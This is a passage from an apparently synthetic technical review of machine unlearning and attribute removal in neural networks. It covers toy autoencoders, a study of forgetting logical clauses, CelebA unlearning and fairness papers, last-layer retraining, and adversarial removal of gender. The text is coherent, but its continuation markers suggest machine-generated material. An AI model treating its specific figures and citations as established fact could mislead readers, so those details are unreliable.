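| Only A, at 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The absolute value gives exactly the right output when B is present, but a larger one when it is absent.

The trained models behaved the same way. In a larger set of 100 models, taking the absolute value reduced the squared error on inputs with B from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as much as restoring the bias did (0.223). On a test that used only inputs with B, the two repairs would have scored about equally. But taking the absolute value gave an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than guessing, while restoring the bias gave 0.815. Even for an input with no attributes, taking the absolute value gave an average B output of 0.77. The same check applies if someone claims to have revived a CelebA classifier's Eyeglasses output, which has to stay low on faces without glasses.

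Suppression can also shrink an output without making it much less informative. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the output ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut off all negative scores, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. Multiplying the output by a constant would have given a working detector of B, so by the definition used here, the attribute had not been removed from the output.

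### Training the encoder as well

When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder during suppression, at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's column in the encoder matrix fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. This length measures how strongly B enters the hidden numbers. Restoring the old bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501. The score of a linear probe trained on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, which would usually pass for successful removal.

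A more flexible probe still found B. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small sets of threshold rules, scored 0.722, down from 0.931. Samanta and colleagues then added random noise a tenth as large as the typical hidden number before suppression. The noise lowered the tree probe's score to 0.502, but only to 0.915 in the models with a frozen encoder.

The surviving signal probably comes mostly from inputs with few or no attributes other than B. In about 21% of inputs, all 15 other attributes are absent. The hidden numbers are then exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, so a threshold can separate the two cases. A probe that ranked these inputs perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.685, which accounts for most of the 0.722. The features of a photograph are never this clean, so the tree probe's success may be weak evidence about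 faces. It does show that a linear probe can perform at chance when the information about B has not been deleted.

Either the penalty on B's output or the training of the other 15 outputs could have weakened B. To separate the two, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 models they had suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each.

| Further training | Length of B's column | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
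|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| The 15 other outputs, normal inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The 15 other outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B almost as much as full suppression had, even though B's own output played no part in the loss. It happened only when B appeared in the inputs. (The linear probe's drop to 0.702 with B absent has another cause. The encoder's other columns moved, which changed the background against which the probe had to find B.)

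B is independent of the other attributes, so any trace of it in their outputs is noise. Suppose another output would be f without B, its target is t, and B adds c·ξ to it, where ξ is B's strength minus its average. The expected squared error is

E[(f + cξ − t)²] = E[(f − t)²] + 2c·E[(f − t)ξ] + c²·E[ξ²].

The middle term is zero because ξ has mean zero and is independent of both f and t. Any nonzero c therefore raises the error, so gradient descent shrinks B's contribution. Samanta and colleagues prove this for a fixed decoder in which B does not switch any ReLU on or off. In their experiment, B's contribution declines similarly when everything trains at once.

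B's output normally counteracts this pressure because it depends on B being in the hidden numbers. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder without a penalty on B, the length of B's column rose to 0.34 on average, though it varied widely between models. Deleting an output and then continuing to train the whole network may therefore remove more of the attribute than deleting the output alone.

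### Forgetting a logical clause

Another kind of small model lets researchers read what a network has learned directly from its weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas. A neuron can test whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1 by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only in that case. They found that trained networks use a similar method, in which all the inputs that belong together share the same group of neurons. The signs of the weights show which inputs belong together, so researchers don't need to train a probe.

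*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to investigate whether unlearning removes knowledge or only inhibits its expression. Its two-layer networks output "yes" if an input satisfies at least one of several clauses. A typical case has 16 variables and four clauses, each requiring four particular variables to be true. "Positive" neurons detect the clauses, and "negative" neurons suppress false alarms from variables that are true but don't complete a clause. Each clause stands for one concept, and the task is to forget one clause and keep the others.

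Kodama and colleagues compared three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do badly on the target clause. The task vector method first trains a copy to do better on the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target. They tuned each method on one formula so that the network no longer detected the target but still detected the other clauses. They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for up to 60 epochs and counted a clause as recovered once the network detected it in 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

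The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses share no variables. A cosine distance of 0 means the clause's weights point in the same direction as before unlearning, and 1 means the directions before and after are unrelated.

| Method | Cosine distance, positive and negative neurons | Median epochs to recover, target data | Runs that recovered, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
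| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 17 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector method left the clause's weights almost unchanged. The network often regained the clause when trained on data that contained no examples of it, which is strong evidence of inhibition. When clauses shared variables, training on the other clauses restored it even more often, in 83% of runs for gradient ascent and 100% for the task vector method.

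Distillation came closest to removal. Its large cosine distances are weak evidence, because the neurons of a network trained from new random weights would not line up with the old ones anyway. The recovery tests are more convincing. Fine-tuning on the other clauses never brought the target back when the clauses shared no variables, and did so in only 6% of runs when they shared some. Fine-tuning on the full original data, which included the target, never brought it back either. Fine-tuning on the target alone brought it back in every run, but that can teach a clause to a network that has no trace of it, so fast relearning from target data is poor evidence that a network had kept the attribute.

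Kodama and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning moved the weights back along the line of the earlier erasure. For each neuron and clause, they measured what fraction of the movement lay along that line. For the task vector method, the fraction averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. Movement in a random direction would average between about 0.3 and 0.4 for clauses of this size, so random drift is a poor explanation. The fraction doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further out along the line, but the clause's return suggests that they moved back.

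The main weakness is the recovery criterion, which counts only inputs that satisfy the target clause. A network that output "yes" for every input would pass it, just as the absolute-value repair would pass a test that used only inputs with B. This is unlikely to explain all the recoveries, because the weights barely changed, but false positive rates reported alongside the recovery times would have shown whether it happened.

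Forgetting can also require a network to learn something. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the original network relies on a shortcut, and only the network retrained without the forgotten data relies on the product of two inputs. They calculated that if the forgotten data is 1% of the total, training on random labels for it leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the product, even with fine-tuning on the remaining data. In the retrained network, the shortcut becomes negligible compared with the product. Gradient ascent does reach the retrained network's balance, but it takes almost as long as retraining from scratch if the shortcut is strong enough.

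### Attributes that occur together

The result about training the other outputs could reverse for real faces, because their attributes are correlated. Training the other 39 outputs in CelebA may then preserve the removed attribute instead of weakening it. If B is correlated with another output's target, the middle term in the equation above can be negative instead of zero, and a trace of B then lowers the error. For example, Wearing Lipstick is strongly correlated with Male in CelebA, so a network that keeps training on lipstick can predict it better by encoding Male.

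In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of benefit in autoencoders that store which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". For 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone. The paper did not test unlearning, but its result suggests that a network can benefit from keeping traces of an attribute that helps it predict others.

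Correlation also affects the directions in which a network stores attributes. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to take opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues saw the same tendency in encoders that were left to learn freely. When they made A and B occur together less often, the share of models that stored the two in nearly opposite directions rose from 5% to 48%. Male and Wearing Lipstick almost never occur together, so a network short of space might store them in opposite directions, and erasing one would then damage the other.

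But this prediction may not hold for CelebA, because opposite pairs form when features are rare and each of the two labels applies to more than 40% of the images. In another of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always occurred together merged into a single direction once they were common enough. A ResNet-50 also has 2,048 numbers in its last feature layer, so it may have room to represent these attributes separately. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests restoration in full-size image classifiers, but on forgotten classes rather than correlated attributes.

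Even the correlation between two labels doesn't determine how a network treats the two attributes. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the image regions that matter most to each output of a CelebA classifier. Blond Hair and Wavy Hair have similar correlations with the Male label, but the regions for Blond Hair were more similar to those for Male than the regions for Wavy Hair were. A toy model that exactly reproduced CelebA's label correlations could therefore still mispredict which attributes an edit of Male would damage.

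## Tests of behaviour: what a changed answer shows

In a small model, researchers can check what remains in the internal features after an output has changed. Three recent studies of unlearning on CelebA images measure success by the outputs, and none trains a probe on the features. Some of their best scores could have been the same even if the features had not changed.

### Forgetting part of a class

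Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained ViT-B, an image transformer, to sort CelebA faces into four classes, one for each combination of Male and Smiling. They then tried to make it forget part of one class, the women with neither the Young nor the Eyeglasses label. The paper is inconsistent about whether these women are smiling. The network had to keep correctly classifying the other women in that class, called the adjacent set, and the faces in the other three classes, called the remote set.

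The method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set at its original value. This also worsens performance on the adjacent set, because its faces look much like the forgotten ones. The second stage restores performance on the adjacent set by gradient descent. Before each step, it removes the parts of the gradient that would change the other two losses.

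Holding the average loss on the forget set constant was not enough, because the network could classify some forgotten images correctly again while giving others a very high loss. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the forget set's losses at the end of the first stage (a₁, a₂, …) and during the second (b₁, b₂, …), and add the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² to the quantity they hold steady.

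The table shows accuracy on test images for the original network and five of the seven methods. SCRUB trains a network to imitate the original on retained images and differ from it on forgotten ones. DELETE also uses imitation.

| Method | Forget set | Adjacent set | Remote set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 67.6% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| SCRUB | 71.1% | 89.2% | 90.6% |
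| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Two-stage method | 25.5% | 75.1% | 92.4% |

A network that scores 0% on both the forget set and the adjacent set never assigns those faces to their class. A developer could get the same result by deleting that class's output from the head. Accuracy on the remote set would then stay the same or rise, since the network could no longer misclassify remote faces as the deleted class. The scores for gradient ascent and DELETE fit this pattern. Both methods train the network's weights and may well have changed the features, but these accuracies can't show whether they did.

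The two-stage method made the network's answers more informative about the forgotten group to anyone who knows which class a face belongs to. To fail on older women without glasses (the forget set) and succeed on the other women in their class (the adjacent set), the network has to distinguish the two groups. An observer can therefore guess that a woman in this class belongs to the forget set if the network misclassifies her, and to the adjacent set otherwise. This guess is right for 74.5% of the forget set and 75.1% of the adjacent set, a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 54% for the original network.

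Cheng and colleagues say they want the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, rather than a match with a retrained reference. That makes sense for correcting a network that learned from wrong labels, as in their experiment on toxic language. But a network that has never seen the forgotten images can still classify some of them correctly. In their experiment with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a network retrained without any dogs still put 63% of the dog pictures in the right broader class, mammals. Their method reduced this to zero.

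### A fairness gain from guessing

Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, applied unlearning to a ResNet-18 that detects smiles, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They measured demographic parity, which compares how often the network outputs "smiling" for men and for women. They also measured equalized odds, which makes the same comparison separately for smiling and non-smiling faces and so detects differences in error rates. The abstract reports an improvement in demographic parity of up to 97.37% on CelebA, "with minimal accuracy loss".

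LoRA, one of the methods in the table, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. A negative reduction means the gap grew.

| Method | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Reduction in parity gap | Reduction in odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.2% | – | – |
| Retraining without the forget set | 87.3% | 92.3% | −29.6% | 1.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.4% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
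| LoRA | 70.5% | 88.3% | −11.8% | 18.8% |
| SCRUB | 79.2% | 91.0% | 57.6% | −71.1% |

Gradient ascent produced the 97% improvement, but it also reduced test accuracy from 94.2% to 50.9%. About half of CelebA's faces smile, so this network is hardly better than random guessing. Random guessing is perfectly fair by both measures, and so is giving every face the same answer. A developer could get close to perfect fairness on these measures by changing only the offset of the Smiling output, and not the features.

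Even a perfect smile detector would have a parity gap of about 14 points, by the estimate above, so a classifier can close the gap only by making mistakes. A perfect detector would have no equalized-odds gap, but the methods that kept the classifier useful did much less to improve this measure. LoRA reduced the odds gap by 19%, while SCRUB widened it by 71%. Retraining without the forget set, which fully removes those images from training, left the odds gap almost unchanged and made the parity gap worse.

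Aylapuram and colleagues also combine their measures into a single score, and gradient ascent ranks first with 0.77. One part of the score, unlearning quality, rises as accuracy on the forget set falls. The retrained reference still classifies 87% of that set correctly, because a network can recognise a smile without having trained on those photographs. Gradient ascent's accuracy is 84 points lower, yet it scores 0.96 out of 1 for quality. The resulting network is close to guessing but still scores 0.58 for usefulness, which has only a quarter of the weight given to each of quality, privacy and speed.

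The paper does not specify which CelebA images were in the forget set, so the 3.4% accuracy is hard to interpret. If the set contained only smiling faces, the network may have stopped outputting "smiling" for them. If it contained both smiling and non-smiling faces, reversing the network's answers would give the right label for 96.6% of the set.

The privacy measure also doesn't test whether the features still encode Male. It measures how well an attack can tell whether a photograph was in the training data. Gradient ascent lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.51, but an attacker who can't tell this may still be able to predict Male from the photograph's features.

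### Deleting an answer from CLIP

Most of the edits in the third study are designed not to change the image features. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, used three versions of CLIP without any training on CelebA. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. They built a classifier by encoding four captions, "a photo of a young woman" and its counterparts for young men, old women and old men. The classifier gives each image the caption whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector, so the caption vectors serve as the head.

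Prompt Erasure and Prompt Reweighting are meant to make CLIP forget young women. Prompt Erasure replaces the young-woman caption's vector with zeros. Prompt Reweighting does the same, but first mixes some of that vector into the other three captions' vectors. The table gives results for the smallest version, ViT-B/32.

| Method | Accuracy on young women | Change, old women | Change, young men | Change, old men |
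|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | 98.8% → 0% | +71.2 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 98.8% → 0% | +70.0 | −14.1 | +28.8 |
| Refusal Vector | 98.8% → 64.3% | +0.1 | −29.9 | −34.5 |

Prompt Erasure and Prompt Reweighting both achieve what the paper calls perfect forgetting (0%), and the result was the same for the other two versions of CLIP. Neither edit changes the image vectors, so anyone with the text encoder can undo it by encoding the four captions again. The original captions distinguished young women with 99% accuracy using these same vectors, so no probe is needed to show that the features still distinguish them.

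Haruna and colleagues' figures imply that Prompt Erasure raised CLIP's accuracy on old women from 25.8% to 97.0%, which they describe as bias moving from one group to another. The method only removes the caption "young woman", so CLIP must previously have chosen that caption for at least 71% of the old women, who now get the right caption because the wrong one is unavailable. Haruna and colleagues also report that fairness got worse, because the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.97. But the lowest accuracy is now zero by design, so the new gap equals the accuracy on the best group.

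The more worrying effect is on young women, who now get one of the three remaining captions. Their average image vector is closer to that of old women (a cosine similarity of 0.945) than to that of young men (0.885), which suggests that CLIP now usually labels them "old woman". If so, the output still shows their gender. The edit removed one combination of Young and Male as a possible answer, but CLIP can still output both attributes in other combinations.

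Refusal Vector does change the image vectors. It finds the direction from the average of the other groups to the average of young women and removes that direction from every image. Accuracy on young women fell only to 64.3%, and average accuracy on the other groups fell from 54.5% to 33.1%. Haruna and colleagues blame the high similarity between the two averages (0.929) and claim to prove that no linear erasure could forget perfectly in such a case. The paper contains no derivation of this, and the claim conflicts with the theorem in *LEACE*, since removing the difference between two averages makes them equal however similar they were at the start. (Refusal Vector then rescales each image vector to length one, which can separate the averages again.)

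Low accuracy on the forgotten group is also the wrong test of erasure. If the image vectors held no information about who is a young woman, CLIP would choose "young woman" equally often for young women and for everyone else. That rate would be its accuracy on young women, and it could be 64% or any other number. Conversely, accuracy can be 0% even when the image vectors keep all of that information.

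### Averaging gender out of the head's training data

Some older experiments also changed only the head, but with the aim of making a classifier fairer and keeping it useful. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, worked as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and freeze its encoder.
2. Pair each face, with features z₁, with a face that has the same label but the other gender, with features z₂.
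3. Give the head the average features, (z₁ + z₂)/2. As the target, use the average of the original classifier's probabilities for the two faces, after softening them so that they are less extreme.
4. Train the head to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target.
5. Add a penalty if the head's output changes when the mixture becomes uneven, λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9.

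A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose gender adds a vector v to the features of every man and subtracts it from those of every woman. In the average of a man and a woman, v cancels, so the head can't learn to use it. But if the head already has some weight on v, training on these averages doesn't push it to reduce that weight. Uneven mixtures do, because v doesn't fully cancel. At λ = 0.9 the mixture contains 0.8 times v, and the penalty applies if this changes the output. The penalty matters because the finished classifier receives each face's own features, with v at full strength.

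The method can also run without gender labels. Du and colleagues train a second network with a loss that exaggerates bias by giving more weight to examples the network already fits well. Within each label, they then split the faces into two halves by this network's confidence and use the halves as a stand-in for gender.

The CelebA experiment used a ResNet-18 to predict Wavy Hair, which ordinary classifiers tend to predict less often for men. The parity ratio in the table is the rate of "wavy" outputs for men divided by the rate for women, so 1 means equal rates. The odds gap is the sum of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate, so the ideal is 0.

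| Part of the head retrained | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 66.8% | 0.836 | −0.290 |
| Last layer only | 64.1% | 0.966 | −0.052 |

Retraining only the last layer nearly equalised the outputs, but the accuracies are poor. About a third of CelebA's images have the Wavy Hair label, so if the test images have similar proportions, always answering "not wavy" would be right about two thirds of the time. As with gradient ascent on Smiling, a classifier could get good fairness scores just because it has become much less informative.

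Du and colleagues have more direct evidence from another dataset, Adult, where the task is to predict from a person's record whether they earn over $50,000 a year. They fitted one linear predictor of gender to the encoder's features and another that imitated the head's decisions. The cosine similarity between the weights for "male" and those for "high income" was 0.272 with the ordinary head and 0.075 with the retrained one. Unlike the output scores above, this measure compares what the head relies on with where the features encode gender. Because the encoder was frozen, the gender predictor worked equally well before and after the head was retrained.

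### Blond men and worst-group accuracy

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a much clearer result on CelebA with a simpler method. The task was to predict Blond Hair with a ResNet-50. Gender can serve as a shortcut because 94% of the blond people in the training images are women. A follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), lists the size of each group.

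| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. It reveals failures that are hard to see in average accuracy. A classifier that misclassified every blond man and got every other image right would have an average accuracy above 99% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

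Kirichenko and colleagues trained the whole network in the ordinary way. They then froze the encoder and replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a balanced set. This set contained all 182 blond men from the validation images and 182 people from each of the other groups. Half the blond people in it are men, so knowing someone's gender no longer helps to predict hair colour. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and averaged the weights over ten random balanced sets.

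Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst, reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy and 92.9% average accuracy. The 0.6-point difference in worst-group accuracy is too small to matter, because sampling alone gives a standard error of more than 2 points if the test set has about as many blond men as the validation set.

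Part of the gain may be unrelated to gender. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, compared with half of the balanced set, so the new layer probably outputs "blond" more readily for everyone. That would help blond men and also explain the lower average accuracy.

The published figures still limit this explanation. Blond men must have been the worst group before retraining, because an accuracy of 46.9% on any larger group would have pulled the average below 95.3%. Even if all the remaining errors were on blond women, the classifier recognised at least 70% of those women as blond, at least 23 points more than for blond men. After retraining, every group's accuracy averaged at least 88.3%, so the gap between any two groups was below 12 points. The accuracy gap between blond men and blond women therefore fell by about half or more.

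The encoder was frozen, so any probe that could recover Male before the retraining can recover it just as well afterwards. Male was decodable to some degree, because the old last layer's output alone separates men from women among blond people with a balanced accuracy of at least 61%. Retraining can therefore make a classifier depend much less on an attribute while the attribute stays just as decodable. The experiment does not show that the dependence ended completely, but ending it completely is possible in principle, as in the two-feature classifier described earlier.

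Even a large improvement in worst-group accuracy isn't evidence that an unlearning method has removed anything from the features. Accuracy gaps are also only an indirect measure of how much a classifier uses gender. Blond men may have shorter or darker hair that is harder to judge, in which case some gap would remain even if the classifier ignored gender.

### Training the whole network can mostly change the head

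Izmailov and colleagues tested whether methods that train every layer also improve the features. They took networks that had been through several kinds of training and retrained the last layer of each. If a method's advantage came from better features for hair colour, it should have remained when every network got a new last layer of the same kind. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Blond Hair, averaged over three runs.

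| Training of the whole network | With its own last layer | With a retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Equal weight for blond and not blond | 46.1% | 88.3% |
| The same, stopped early | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| Equal weight for all four groups | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| The same, stopped early | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 91.1% |

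The networks' original accuracies span 47 points, but after retraining the last layers, the accuracies differ by less than 6. The best version of Group DRO gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that its original one was already close to the best possible. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods succeed mainly by weighting the features better rather than by learning better features.

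The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, shows the same separation. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about 5 points below the best, but it had the highest once it was given a new last layer.

This matters for unlearning studies that update all the weights, including the encoder's, as Cheng and colleagues did, because a large change in the answers may still come mostly from the last layer. However, Izmailov and colleagues' main comparison measures how well the features encode hair colour, and two networks could match on that while encoding gender to different degrees.

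They also trained a last layer to predict gender from the same features. For many of the networks, gender became less predictable during training on hair colour. Ordinary training can thus weaken an attribute unintentionally, much as training the other outputs did in the small models. But the classifiers still relied on gender, as the 44% for ordinary training shows.

Later work extended the method. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 version by Qiu and colleagues that needs no balanced set because it gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks of many designs on CelebA and raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2% with ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger image collection. A related network whose encoder was not trained on CelebA reached 88.3%, which shows how much information about a face a general encoder can supply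 without being trained on faces for the task.

### When changing the head is enough

A classifier affects people only through its outputs, so if the goal is fairness in one finished classifier, it may be enough to stop the head from using gender. Du and colleagues favour this approach because it is hard to be sure that an encoder has lost all information about a sensitive attribute, and because removing that information can also remove useful information. In their experiments, adversarial training, which trains the encoder to hide the attribute, reduced accuracy more than this approach did. Retraining a last layer also takes little compute, and Kirichenko and colleagues could do it in minutes even for a dataset of more than a million images.

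The argument holds only while the classifier stays unchanged. In Izmailov and colleagues' table, Group DRO reaches 90.6% at its best checkpoint and 66.3% at the end of training, although a new last layer does about equally well on both. Further training brought back much of the reliance on gender, even though Group DRO is designed to prevent it. The same would probably happen if a developer repaired the head and later fine-tuned it on ordinary, unbalanced data.

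The repair also covers only the groups in the balanced set. Training required the new Blond Hair layer to work equally well for men and women, but not for young and old people. Each new group needs labels and enough examples, and CelebA's validation images contain only 182 blond men even before they are divided further.

Reuse of the encoder is a more serious problem. Companies often train one encoder and attach heads for many tasks. If another team trains a head for Attractive on the same features, it may learn to use gender again because that label correlates with Male, and repairing the hair-colour head does not prevent this. Anyone who obtains the features could also train a head to predict gender, as Izmailov and colleagues did with logistic regression.

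## Probing the features after training against an attribute

To hide gender from someone who has the features, a developer has to change the encoder, usually by training it against a second predictor that predicts gender from its features. If that predictor fails, gender may still be present, because a new predictor trained on the finished features often does better.

### What ordinary training leaves in the features

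Overlearned attributes, which the training task did not call for, can be easy to recover. In *Variational Latent Entropy Estimation Disentanglement*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied a face recognition network trained only to tell people apart. Predictors trained afterwards on its features recovered gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy on people who were not in their training data.

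A network's features can encode an attribute even if encoding it doesn't help the network fit its training data. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained a network on only colour photographs to recognise ten kinds of object. A linear predictor trained on the network's features could still tell colour images from grey ones with 82% accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found something similar in networks trained on tweets. They trained one network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using data in which sentiment was unrelated to the author's race. A new predictor recovered race from the network's features with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained directly on race reached 83.9%.

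For CelebA networks trained only on Smiling, Guo and colleagues report accuracies of 60% to 66% for predicting Male. Some of the gap from 96% may be real, since Izmailov and colleagues found that training on hair colour can make gender less predictable. But Guo and colleagues' predictor was probably also weak, for reasons given below.

### Training the encoder against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second head, called the adversary, which predicts the unwanted attribute from the features. For a Smiling classifier that should not encode Male, each training step works as follows:

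1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into features.
2. The Smiling head and the adversary make their predictions. Call their losses T and V.
3. The training program adjusts the Smiling head to lower T and the adversary to lower V.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower T − λV, so that the features help the Smiling head and hinder the adversary. The number λ sets how much the second aim counts.

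In practice, a single backward pass can do all of this. A special layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. (Some methods use a concept activation vector in place of a trained adversary.)

An attribute can remain in the features even when the adversary does no better than guess. As an extreme example, suppose one feature is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary has learned to predict "male" from +1. The encoder can make those predictions wrong by swapping the two signs. The adversary then learns the new signs, the encoder swaps them again, and so on. Over many rounds, the adversary is right about half the time, although the feature always identifies everyone's gender. A predictor trained after the encoder has stopped changing would be right every time.

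Elazar and Goldberg therefore froze each finished encoder and trained a fresh predictor, which they called the attacker, with the same design and data as the adversary. In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, but the attacker's was 56.0%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on every attribute. The table gives all four main comparisons.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
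|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mentions another user, race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mentions another user, gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mentions another user, age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first case, but less than a quarter in the last two. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker did even better, reaching 59.7% on race.

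Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had learned to hide race only in the training tweets. If so, an attacker should have failed on those tweets, but it reached up to 64.3% accuracy on a held-out part of them. Rare words explain some of the leakage. The tweets for which attackers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than the others. The encoder may have seen those words too seldom to learn to hide them.

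Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. A larger λ or a larger adversary helped in some cases and hurt in others, and no setting removed all the leakage.

### Adversarial training on CelebA

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on 39 CelebA attributes, all except Male. They changed the encoder's objective slightly, training it to make the adversary give both genders equal probability. The loss T − λV rewards the encoder most when the adversary is confidently wrong, but if the adversary is always wrong about a two-valued attribute, flipping its predictions recovers the attribute perfectly.

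They measured mean average precision (mAP) over 34 attributes, weighting the images so that men and women with an attribute counted equally. They also measured bias amplification. For an attribute more common among women, this is the share of women among the images that the network labels with the attribute, minus their share among the images that have it. A positive value means that the network exaggerates the association.

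| Training | mAP | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Separate heads for men and women | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Showing rare combinations more often | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Adversarial training lowered precision and nearly doubled bias amplification. The two better methods don't try to hide gender. One uses a shared encoder with two heads, one trained on each gender, and adds their scores for a new photograph. The other repeats images of rare combinations, such as a man with an attribute seen mostly in women.

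The results reveal little about how much gender information was left. Wang and colleagues searched over many settings, counted a model as debiased if a gender classifier's accuracy fell by at least 1%, and chose the debiased model with the highest mAP. If the gender classifier started at 98% accuracy, for example, a model that lowered it to 97% would qualify. Choosing by mAP also favours models that removed little, since removal tends to lower precision. The 2.8-point loss therefore comes from one lightly screened adversarial model, and actually removing gender could cause a much larger loss. It is also unclear whether the gender classifier was the adversary itself or a newly trained predictor.

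Wang and colleagues studied an artificial version of the problem, using photographs of ten kinds of object. They turned some of the photographs grey, so that five kinds were 95% colour and the other five were 95% grey. A new predictor trained on the network's features distinguished colour from grey with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it. Half of the images were grey, so guessing would give only 50%. The network's accuracy at classifying the objects fell from 88.5% to about 84%.

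In *Learning to Ignore*, Boedi and Grabner (2021) tried to avoid training an encoder against an adversary. They added a loss that pulls each person's features towards the nearest features of someone with the same label but the other gender. They applied it to a CelebA classifier for Attractive, which consisted of a frozen general-purpose encoder and a trainable layer. When they made the added loss strong enough to remove the gender gap in the outputs, accuracy fell to about 55%.

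### Removing Male from a Smiling classifier

Guo and colleagues' attribute unlearning method belongs to the same family, although they describe it in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(z; A) measures, in bits, how much information the features z contain about the attribute A. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

The network is split at a middle layer. The layers above the split train on Smiling in the usual way, but their errors don't affect the layers below. Those lower layers, the encoder, train only on a separate loss, which small helper networks estimate. One helper tries to reconstruct the image x from the features z, and its success is used to estimate I(z; x), the information z contains about x. Another predicts the Smiling label y to estimate I(z; y), and a third, the adversary, predicts the Male attribute A to estimate I(z; A).

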